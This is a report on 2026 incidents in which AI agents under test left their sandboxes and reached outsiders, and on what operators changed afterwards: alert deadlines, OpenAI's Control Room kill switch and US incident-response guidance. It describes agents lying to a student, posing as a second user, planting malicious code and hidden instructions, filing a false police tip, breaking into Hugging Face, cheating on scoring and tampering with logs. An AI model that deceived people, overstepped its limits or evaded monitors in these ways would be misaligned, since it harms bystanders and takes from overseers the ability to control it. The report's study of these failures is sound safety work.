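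Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for projects to help with after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications when he spotted the hidden code and posted a warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless, edited it to look innocent, and used a second account to pose as another user who supported it. Demir told Reuters, in an interview published by NDTV as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, that he had assumed the agent was a human "because it was clearly lying to me".

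Demir began to doubt his conclusion when both accounts disagreed with him. He ran the code in his own sandbox, asked Claude to help him evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change. The agent had also sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and another developer, some with malicious downloads, and had left hidden instructions for the maintainer's AI coding assistant. AISI found no resulting harm but said the margin was narrow in several cases because avoiding harm depended on people being vigilant.

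### The alert and the first hour

On the morning of 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the proposed change on GitHub. Staff declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines.

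They also suspended access to Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol across the institute. Over the following hours and days, they reviewed all 122 runs, scanning the transcripts with software and having experts analyse them. Stopping everything was sensible because nobody yet knew how many runs were affected, and the delay did little harm compared with another message to a stranger.

The response was fast once it began, but the alert was partly luck. The agent triggered it by using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The unsanctioned activity lasted up to three days, and an agent that could do the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

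Outsiders noticed trouble while the agents were still running. Demir was arguing with one of the agents, and GitHub had suspended an agent's account over malicious projects, a decision the agent appealed. But neither could tell that the accounts belonged to a British government test, so they couldn't ask anyone to stop it.

The institute notified GitHub before publishing its account and worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users it had dealt with. The institute also contacted the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI, and plans an independent review by METR. Anthropic also intends to study the transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic, 2026).

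*Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage*, by Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare, reports that Anthropic, when asked about the incident, pointed to a statement that the test conditions were deliberately permissive and unlike those of its released models. This matters for estimating the risk from released models, but it makes no difference to the maintainer, who met the agent under the permissive conditions.

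### People who had agreed to no test

Unlike the volunteers in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, the maintainer of myNetwork hadn't agreed to take part in a test and couldn't withdraw, because nobody had mentioned it. If the maintainer had accepted the change, the program's users would also have been at risk.

Demir lost time, and two accounts publicly told him he was wrong while he was trying to build a reputation with employers. The institute's report correctly lists human review among the things that limited the damage, but the institute hadn't arranged that review. It came from a student and a maintainer looking after their own interests. An operator planning a test shouldn't count on such people as a safety measure, because they don't know anyone is relying on them.

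Other tests have also affected outsiders. An executive at the security company Mitiga estimated in TechRadar that about half the incidents four developers disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such incidents, but the named victims include Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. None of the named victims was training or testing an advanced agent when it was affected.

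### An email the test had asked for

A model can also contact outsiders after its operator asks it to contact someone else. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which an early version of the model was asked to leave its sandbox and send a message to the researcher running the evaluation. The model got out and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting it. It also posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

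The test brief therefore covered the email but not the posts. The email was also a sign that the model had got out, and it reached someone who was away from work and may not have been able to halt the run. If a message means the model has succeeded, software should stop the run as soon as the message is sent, without waiting for the recipient to read it.

The recipient also needs a rule, and the safest is to call the on-call responder through a channel the model can't reach, without replying or opening any attachments. A reply could give the model new instructions or information during a run whose limits have already failed. The same rule should apply to a surprising email that appears to come from a colleague, since the agent in the UK test invented people.

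### Two instructions about where to publish

In an internal OpenAI test, the brief did specify where the model could send its results, but the instructions for the task itself conflicted with it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes the test. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but under the contest's instructions, entrants submit their results publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, after spending an hour finding a way out of the sandbox.

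Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission because they couldn't get out of the test environment, so the conflict between the two documents caused no harm until a more persistent model was tested. If staff had reviewed those failed attempts as near-misses, they could have corrected the instructions before testing the new model.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one of the six while another company, Prime Intellect, was evaluating it on the same contest, so Prime Intellect's result depended partly on work by OpenAI's model. No outsider seems to have been harmed, and several benefited.

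OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of this and similar incidents, and rebuilt its monitoring before restoring access. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and trained the new model to do better. That training could help when a model forgets a limit, but it wouldn't settle which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow, so the brief has to say that its own limits override anything in the task materials.

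### A false tip about a murder

On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its task, which wasn't a security test, was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which invited tips from the public.

In the tip, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, and the model left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the police would have had no one to contact.

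The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions leaves everything else to the model's judgment, and whoever writes the list can't foresee every page the model will visit. An instruction to read pages but send nothing would have covered the police form even if nobody had anticipated it.

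Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists four kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company attributes most of what it found to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. The false tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing was blocking the model. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis may change its view.

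In two other cases, staff had tried to prevent a real submission. They told Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form and stop before the final step, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model was supposed to use a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real one when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Software that blocked the final submission would have helped with Haiku's mistake, but a written instruction couldn't have helped much because the model already had the right one.

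Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. The police did not know what had happened until Anthropic told them on 7 October, after 81 days. These dates come from the police, who say Anthropic gave them the discovery date. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* dates the notification to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The police account is probably right, since Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic and the police met on 8 October, the day after the notification.

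The police website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay was partly due to the order in which Anthropic searched its records. ITmedia reports that in July the company first reviewed security tests that were supposed to be offline, before moving on to tests that used real websites. That order made sense after the break-ins, but it postponed the review of tests in which staff already knew the model could reach the public.

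Staff could have found the tip without reading every transcript. Software could have listed every form, message and post that left the test, and a person could have read that much shorter list. The model sent the tip late on a Saturday night, so a review on the next working day, Monday 20 July, would have found it. The police would still have received a false statement, but they would have learned it was false within days.

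Anthropic thinks the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't check this for most of the cases because the company hasn't named most of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House.

### Should operators use the live internet?

The main argument for testing on the live internet is accuracy. A human attacker can download tools and look things up, so a test without internet access may underestimate what the attacker could do with a model. If a government then treats a dangerous model as safe, the people harmed as a result won't have consented either. Practice copies of websites can also break, as the government form did, and a model may behave differently if it detects that a site is artificial.

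But the live internet can also make a test less accurate. In the UK runs, agents found what earlier agents had left on GitHub, and in the speedrun one company's model used a method that another company's model had published. Neither could have happened in a sealed environment that staff reset after each run.

The UK institute already restricted network access more finely in all its other evaluations. If the agents on the cyber ranges needed the internet mainly for tools, staff could have put the tools in the sandbox or allowed downloads from a short list of sites. An open connection lets an agent both inspect code and contact the person who maintains it, but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that a research agent may have permission to do only the first.

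Some tests need people, such as a test of whether an agent will deceive a maintainer. The operator could recruit programmers who agree in advance that an AI agent may contact them in the coming months, and give them sealed copies of their projects to maintain. They wouldn't know which messages came from the agent, so the test would keep most of its surprise. Recruiting them would cost more than using strangers, and programmers who expect an attack would probably be more careful than usual.

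In response, Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. The UK institute will still allow access when staff can justify it, and it is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's rule is safer for outsiders while it lasts, but it prevents the company from running some useful tests. The institute's rule depends on how carefully staff examine each justification. It would be stronger if every approval expired when a more capable model joined the test, because the institute's earlier judgment became unsafe when that happened.

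### What the written steps could look like

None of the four tests seems to have had a written procedure for an outsider who notices something wrong. An agent using an invented identity won't tell people who runs it, so publishing an email address is not enough. The operator has to attach the contact details to something the agent can't change, such as the network address its traffic comes from, and block services like Tor that hide that address. It can also warn the security teams of large platforms before a test. With such a warning, GitHub's staff could have called the institute when they suspended the agent's account, and the maintainer would not have needed to know about the test.

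Whoever answers an outsider's call needs the power to halt the run. National Law Review lists inbound reporting channels among the preparations that US agencies recommended in October, but a channel to a press office would have been of little use to Demir during the argument.

| Point to settle | Possible rule | Case it would have helped with | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending | The agent may read approved sites. Software blocks posts, emails, forms and new accounts unless the approver has allowed them | UK runs, police tip | On some sites, simply opening a page can change something |
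| Conflicting instructions | Staff search the task materials for anything that contradicts the brief | OpenAI's public posting | The agent may find other instructions during the run |
| Unexpected messages | The recipient doesn't reply, and calls the on-call responder by phone | Emailed researcher | The recipient may not realise that a model wrote the message |
| Calls from outsiders | A person who can halt runs answers at any hour while an agent is online | UK runs | Hoax calls will stop some good runs |
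| Review | A person reads everything the agent sent by the end of the next working day | Police tip | Harm may already have happened |
| Notice | The operator tells affected people within a day of confirming that its agent contacted them | Police tip | The first notice may contain errors |

The last rule in the table would require operators to notify people before the investigation is complete. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, although in July it had contacted the organisations affected by its models' break-ins within about three days of identifying the incidents. It is reasonable to delay a full account for technical checks, but not a first notice. The police needed to know only which tip was false and whom to call at Anthropic, and the company could have sent the rest later.

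## OpenAI since July 2026: who is alerted, who stops a run and who restarts it

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI's staff learned that their agents had broken into the AI hosting company Hugging Face. Staff had seen signs of trouble for almost eight weeks before that. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, after the agents had escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's responders had already investigated two alerts about that kind of test. They let the run continue after one, and after the other they repaired a server and the tests restarted two days later. OpenAI has since changed who gets an alert, how long staff have to decide, and how a run stops.

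### Signs that staff saw before the break-in

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. The agents worked in separate sandboxes but could all download software from one internal server. In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other notes on that server. The table shows the staff's part in what followed, based on the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

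| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent using the server as a message board, and forbidden internet access | The server stayed in use |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | The server had failed, and an intruder had gained an administrator's control of it | Responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they had found |
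| 7 July | No new alert | The hacking tests resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public account of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Responders investigated and stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |

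Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. "Failed to act on" better describes 27 June. More monitoring wouldn't have changed that decision, because the responders had already worked out that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They still thought the run could continue, perhaps because scanning a network looks normal in a hacking test.

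The decision to restart on 7 July probably did more harm. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although responders had identified it a week before the server failed. They treated the failure as a security flaw and fixed that flaw. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different one. If the procedure had required whoever approved the restart to read every earlier alert about the test, that person would have learned that the agents were cooperating.

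Hugging Face had detected the intruder on its own. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI discovered its agents' role through an alert triggered by their activity inside OpenAI, not by the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not touched OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to make the connection.

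Shutting everything down took ten days. Staff blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work with the research models mainly responsible. They later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July, so OpenAI evidently had no complete list of where its models were running.

The test instructions may have contributed to the incident too. In preliminary experiments afterward, OpenAI replaced the sparse instructions it uses for research tests with the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product. This could reduce the agents' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its previous level. Because the experiments changed both the instructions and the software, they don't show how much better instructions alone would have helped.

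### What the outside investigators examined

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary under the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs.

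Staff who read transcripts the next morning would have been too late to stop the agents from developing that cheat, and the records they read might have been altered. An operator who relies on logs therefore needs to copy each entry, as soon as it is written, to a place that agents can't reach.

Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, picked out a passage in which an agent concluded that another agent had uploaded malicious data to Hugging Face, and declined to take part. OpenAI wasn't yet running its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests, so no one saw the agent's conclusion in time. With a reliable way to alert staff, the agent might have been the first to report the break-in.

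METR's investigators set out to understand the agents, and the account of what staff knew and decided comes almost entirely from OpenAI, which says it is still examining the practices that shaped its response. OpenAI could redact METR's report, although METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except in the cases it notes. One reader in the LessWrong discussion called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

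In late July, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's proposal concentrates on why the models misbehaved. An investigator would also need to ask the on-call staff why they let the run continue on 27 June, since the same reasons could lead staff to let a different model's run continue.

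### Thirty minutes to show that an alert is false

OpenAI's new alert procedure relies on several automatic checks before a person is involved, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Software looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and a reviewer model then examines that model's reasoning and tool use. Another agent can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person should step in.

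If the monitors find something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. The safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

That last requirement would probably have changed the decision of 27 June. The on-call staff had asked, in effect, whether the activity was serious enough to justify stopping. Under the August rule they would have had to show that the alert was false, which it wasn't. A responder could still call an alert false on the grounds that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking. OpenAI has promised a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised communication between runs,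 and this list would leave less room for that argument.

The deadline also helps when responders are overloaded. Suppose 100 alerts arrive in a day and each takes 20 minutes to clear (both figures are invented). That is more than 33 hours of work, too much for one person on duty. The deadline makes staff pause the runs whose alerts they can't clear in time, rather than let the agents carry on while the alerts wait. But a responder who has paused several harmless runs may start to dismiss alerts hastily to avoid another complaint.

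According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI applies this procedure to evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Reinforcement learning is training in which software rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI extended the procedure to all tool use by its newer Astra model after concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models.

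In August, OpenAI was still working on software that would end an evaluation if the person it paged didn't respond. It also planned to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected outsiders, and approve a return to service. Three teams are involved in an alert, and any one of them should be able to pause the run alone. Otherwise each may wait for another to act, and the research team has the strongest interest in letting the run finish.

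### September's fast alert and slow stop

On 20 September, an incident tested OpenAI's new procedure. A model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues, in a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) describes how the model found a gap in the network settings and contacted a public chatbot. It first asked for the capital of France to check that the connection worked. Of its next 18 questions, 14 contained clues about the author. In the other four, it asked how to search the web, open websites or find another way out.

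Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after July had not been enough. The monitor flagged the connection within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the system that should have automatically shut down the run failed. The run continued for two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

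Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes of the alert unless they could show it was false. The run therefore lasted about two hours too long. Staff may have been slow to decide, or they may have decided quickly but been unable to stop the run. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) stresses the failed kill switch. The two explanations call for different repairs, since a clearer deadline might speed up a decision but would not fix a broken stop command.

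Testing the stop command on a dummy run beforehand is less reassuring if each research team writes its own shutdown code, because a command that stops one job may not stop another.

### Control Room and approval before a run

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's answer to that problem, a central system that can cut off a job's access to the model. According to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, when a researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation, its code requests an identification number from Control Room. A job that involves an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, a written argument with evidence that the work is safe enough to go ahead.

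Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. When a monitor or a researcher orders a stop, Control Room marks the job as terminated and the engine refuses any further requests from it. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine stores permissions briefly to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

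OpenAI put the control in the inference engine because research jobs use many different programs that change often. The engines' code is much more uniform, so the control still applies to a job whose author forgot to add a shutdown function.

If Control Room itself fails, the engines refuse all requests until it recovers. When OpenAI announced the system on 9 November, this already applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. This is safer than letting unsupervised jobs continue, but it means a small fault can stop research. If Control Room were unavailable 0.1% of the time (an invented figure), research would stop for almost nine hours a year. Researchers who lose work this way may be tempted to bypass the system,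 and OpenAI says it constantly checks for models running outside it.

In August OpenAI relied partly on telling staff what they could not do. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until their training runs met the new requirements, as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. An instruction like that works only if everyone hears it, remembers it and obeys it under a deadline. With Control Room, a researcher who forgets or ignores the rule and starts an agent without registering the job should now get no output from the model.

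This prevents oversights better than it prevents bad approvals. The system can confirm that someone has approved a safety case, but not that the argument in it is sound. It isn't clear who at OpenAI gives that approval. A researcher could copy an old safety case with a few changes, and the approver might recognise most of the text and skim the rest.

An approval can also become outdated. OpenAI doesn't trust the jobs' own code because it changes all the time, and the same reasoning applies to the safety case, since someone may give the agent a new tool a week after the approver signs. A sensible rule would cancel the approval whenever the model, the tools or the network access changes, and Control Room could then refuse output until someone approves the new version.

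### How long a stop could take

OpenAI's stated time limits for the alert, the decision and the stop add up to 60 minutes and 35 seconds. The table compares these limits with the times from the September incident and from a replay in which OpenAI ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. All the times come from OpenAI, either directly or through press reports based on its accounts.

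| Stage | Stated limit | September incident | Replay of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the alert | 30 minutes after a concern surfaces | Within 15 minutes of the connection | About 30 minutes after the escape |
| Until a person starts review | None | 3 minutes after the alert | Not tested |
| Until the decision | 30 minutes | Unclear | Not tested |
| Until output stops | 35 seconds, since November | The run ended about two and a half hours after the alert | Not tested |

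In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If staff had then used the full half-hour to decide and the stop had taken 35 seconds, they would have ended the run more than 29 hours before the break-in.

The replay tests only whether the monitors would have detected the activity. OpenAI built or expanded the monitors after it knew what the agents had done, so they had an advantage they won't have with an unfamiliar attack. The replay also can't show that the responders would have made the right decision, and on 27 June responders who understood the activity let it continue.

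The first half-hour of the 60-minute total begins only when the monitors notice something, so an attack they miss has no time limit. OpenAI describes that half-hour as a goal, and a responder may be slow to answer at night. The total also assumes that staff know which job to stop. In July the activity was spread over about 1,200 agents, and stopping one would have left the others running.

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes three or four actions in 35 seconds and about 360 in an hour. A group of 1,200 such agents would take more than 430,000 actions in the hour before the stop took effect.

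Ending a model's output also doesn't undo what it has already done. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process behind a stopped job may keep running, although it gets no further output from the model. In July OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July agents in a separate run, using a different model, had found keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain control of the server. A stop procedure therefore needs a cleanup step, in which a named person confirms that nothing useful to the next agent remains.

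OpenAI can shorten the total time to stop a run by leaving people out of the most urgent decisions. The Insider reports that the monitoring model can instruct Control Room to stop a job. That removes the half-hour for a human decision, leaving only the time the monitor takes to detect a problem plus 35 seconds. An automatic stop suits a technical tripwire, such as an outside connection from a sealed sandbox. It is harder to justify when the monitor has only flagged possible bad intentions, because a wrong stop could waste days of training.

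Outsiders can't yet judge how well OpenAI strikes that balance. CIOL notes that the company hasn't published independent tests of Control Room, the number of jobs it has stopped, or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Those figures would be more useful than the 35-second figure, which covers only the shortest part of the process.

### Eleven days, then a restart

After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Insider. In August, OpenAI had also kept many jobs paused until staff moved them to more secure environments, starting with research on safety and alignment.

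When training resumed in October, OpenAI had cut the models off from the internet. This was a broader repair than the one in early July, when staff fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests within two days. An offline environment also protects against some undiscovered flaws, provided it really is offline. OpenAI also had its strongest models search for ways out. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the new weaknesses they found, including further routes to the internet. An operator should repeat such a search whenever a stronger model arrives.

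It is not clear who approved the restart. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, assesses safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits outside management, also oversees safety. Either may have reviewed the decision. In August the company had promised to settle who approves a return to service. A restart is a good time to publish the answer, along with the conditions that person had to check.

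Zinner questions whether a company that has lost control of a model should decide alone when to try again. The company knows the system best, and an outside reviewer might need weeks to understand a repair that engineers could explain in an afternoon. But every day of delay also hurts the company competitively. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The US guidance of October 2026 relies on senior leaders, who feel this competitive pressure most, to approve a restart.

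An outside reviewer could confirm only that the company had met its own conditions for restarting, rather than approve the restart itself. The reviewer would then not have to redo the engineering. The company would write down the conditions on the first day of the pause, before the cost had built up, which would make it harder for managers to lower the standard in the second week. OpenAI published its detailed account of the new defences 22 days after training resumed, too late for outsiders to comment on whether the defences were ready.

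Anthropic has also delayed work. InfoCom reports that it postponed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any safety incident. Staff have time to prepare for a planned delay, but in a pause after an incident they have to investigate, repair the system and argue about the restart at the same time.

### Reviews between research, staff use and release

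OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, the company relies mainly on the sandbox and on monitoring, because it can't yet count on the model to behave. As the model gets more access, its alignment and the limits built into the surrounding software become more important.

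The review before internal deployment matters even though no customer is involved. According to IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give a model wider internet access and let it use Slack, the company's code and its internal systems. A model that misbehaved with that access could do more damage than in a sealed test. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

The post is less definite about who can refuse. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" gives staff no clear rule about which models need a review. Whoever decides that has a good deal of power, and the post doesn't identify them.

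Anthropic reportedly allowed 24 hours for a review of Claude Mythos Preview before its staff could use the model widely. If the figure is right, the review had a fixed minimum length, which OpenAI's description does not mention. This is an advantage because an impatient manager could not shorten the review unnoticed. But a day is short for a model built to work alone, because it cannot include even one run as long as the 34-hour runs in which Anthropic's and the UK institute's agents later went out of bounds. Running many shorter tests in parallel would still miss behaviour that appears only after 30 hours. The minimum could depend on how long staff will let the model work unattended, so that a model intended for three-day tasks has to complete several of them under observation first.

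Once staff are using a model, much of the authority to restart it passes to them. Before OpenAI restored staff access to the long-task model that had posted its contest results publicly, it added a monitor that watches the whole session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and may let the model continue if the alert seems false. The user knows the task and can answer quickly, but also wants the result and has only the model's work and perhaps its explanation to go by. When the alert concerns a security boundary, someone from another team should decide whether the model continues, as the three teams do in research.

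OpenAI tested this monitor by replaying a small set of earlier sessions. The monitor caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be minor. As with the July replay, OpenAI chose the cases and graded the results itself.

The clearest sign that OpenAI will refuse to move a model forward came at the last stage, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra from public release in September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model didn't quite meet the standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models. The same persistence had helped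 the agents in July to keep looking for a way out, so a reviewer who sees a model finish more tasks should check how it finished them.

These reviews depend heavily on whether monitors can follow what a model is doing. For example, OpenAI says a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that does not. According to InfoCom, the company has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and it proposes that developers be required to show they can still monitor a model before it passes a shared capability limit.

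The outside assessors that OpenAI signed in November could test part of this. OpenAI describes their work as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, plans to assess whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its developers. Another, Goodfire, will study how to monitor training runs by looking inside the model. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Access to the alerts, including those that responders dismissed, would be the most useful for testing the alert procedure, if it came with the time of each decision and the responder's reason.

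## Official guidance and law: the US key practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. NIST, the standards agency, wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises companies and public bodies on defending their networks. They published it on 16 October, after the summer's break-ins. Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the practices, although other laws may already require some of the same things.

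An executive order now requires US agencies to call AI "super intelligence", or SI, in most of their official writing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) gives the order's number as 14434. The "SI agents" in the new guidance are therefore today's generative models, connected to software that lets them act. The guidance's title could mislead readers of early work on containment, which used "superintelligence" for an AI far beyond the best human minds. CAISI, the government's testing centre, is now called CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

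### Control incidents and near-misses

A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant action that compromises a policy, control or security measure the operator imposed to set the scope of the task or to keep people in charge. The measure can be implicit, so an action may count even if the operator never thought to forbid it. Anthropic arguably had a control incident when its model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, even though the model's instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms.

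The action must also be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the agent will read, and the actions of a model that someone deliberately built with a hidden backdoor. An action can still count if human error made it possible. The agencies give exploiting a misconfiguration as an example, so the break-ins from Irregular's test environments would count.

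The definition works well for some of the earlier cases. Anthropic instructed Claude Mythos Preview to leave its sandbox and message a researcher, but the model's posts on public websites were uninstructed. OpenAI's speedrun test is harder to classify because the model had conflicting instructions about where to publish. Persuasion is also hard to classify, because if a model talks a tester into ordering it to do something forbidden, the action may then count as instructed. The persuasion would still be uninstructed, but investigators would have to recognise it as the incident.

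An expert at BeyondTrust, which sells software for managing identities and access, objects that the distinction is hard to apply because responders usually don't know an agent's intention at the time. They do have its credentials, its permissions and a log of its actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises the argument, from an article that BeyondTrust sponsored. The company benefits if customers agree that investigators should start with credentials, but the difficulty is real. It matters less if staff stop the agent first and classify the event later, since an agent following an attacker's instructions is at least as dangerous as one acting without instructions.

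The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's computer systems causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without hacking anything.

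A near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The notes that OpenAI's agents left each other in May, weeks before they broke into Hugging Face, were at least a near-miss. Counting such events gives staff a reason to record them while the underlying problems are still easy to fix.

### What the practices ask of people

The Vanguard USA quotes CISA as saying the guidance is aimed particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards or other high-risk, non-public systems". The table lists the main tasks for staff under each practice.

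| Practice | Main tasks for staff |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Decide what the agent may reach, state its limits in its instructions, and attack the controls before relying on them |
| 2. Readiness | Assess the risk, get leaders' approval, score severity, hold drills and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's boundary, then watch the model, its software, the host machine and the network |
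| 4. Securing the monitors | Try to defeat the monitors, and keep agents away from them and their logs |
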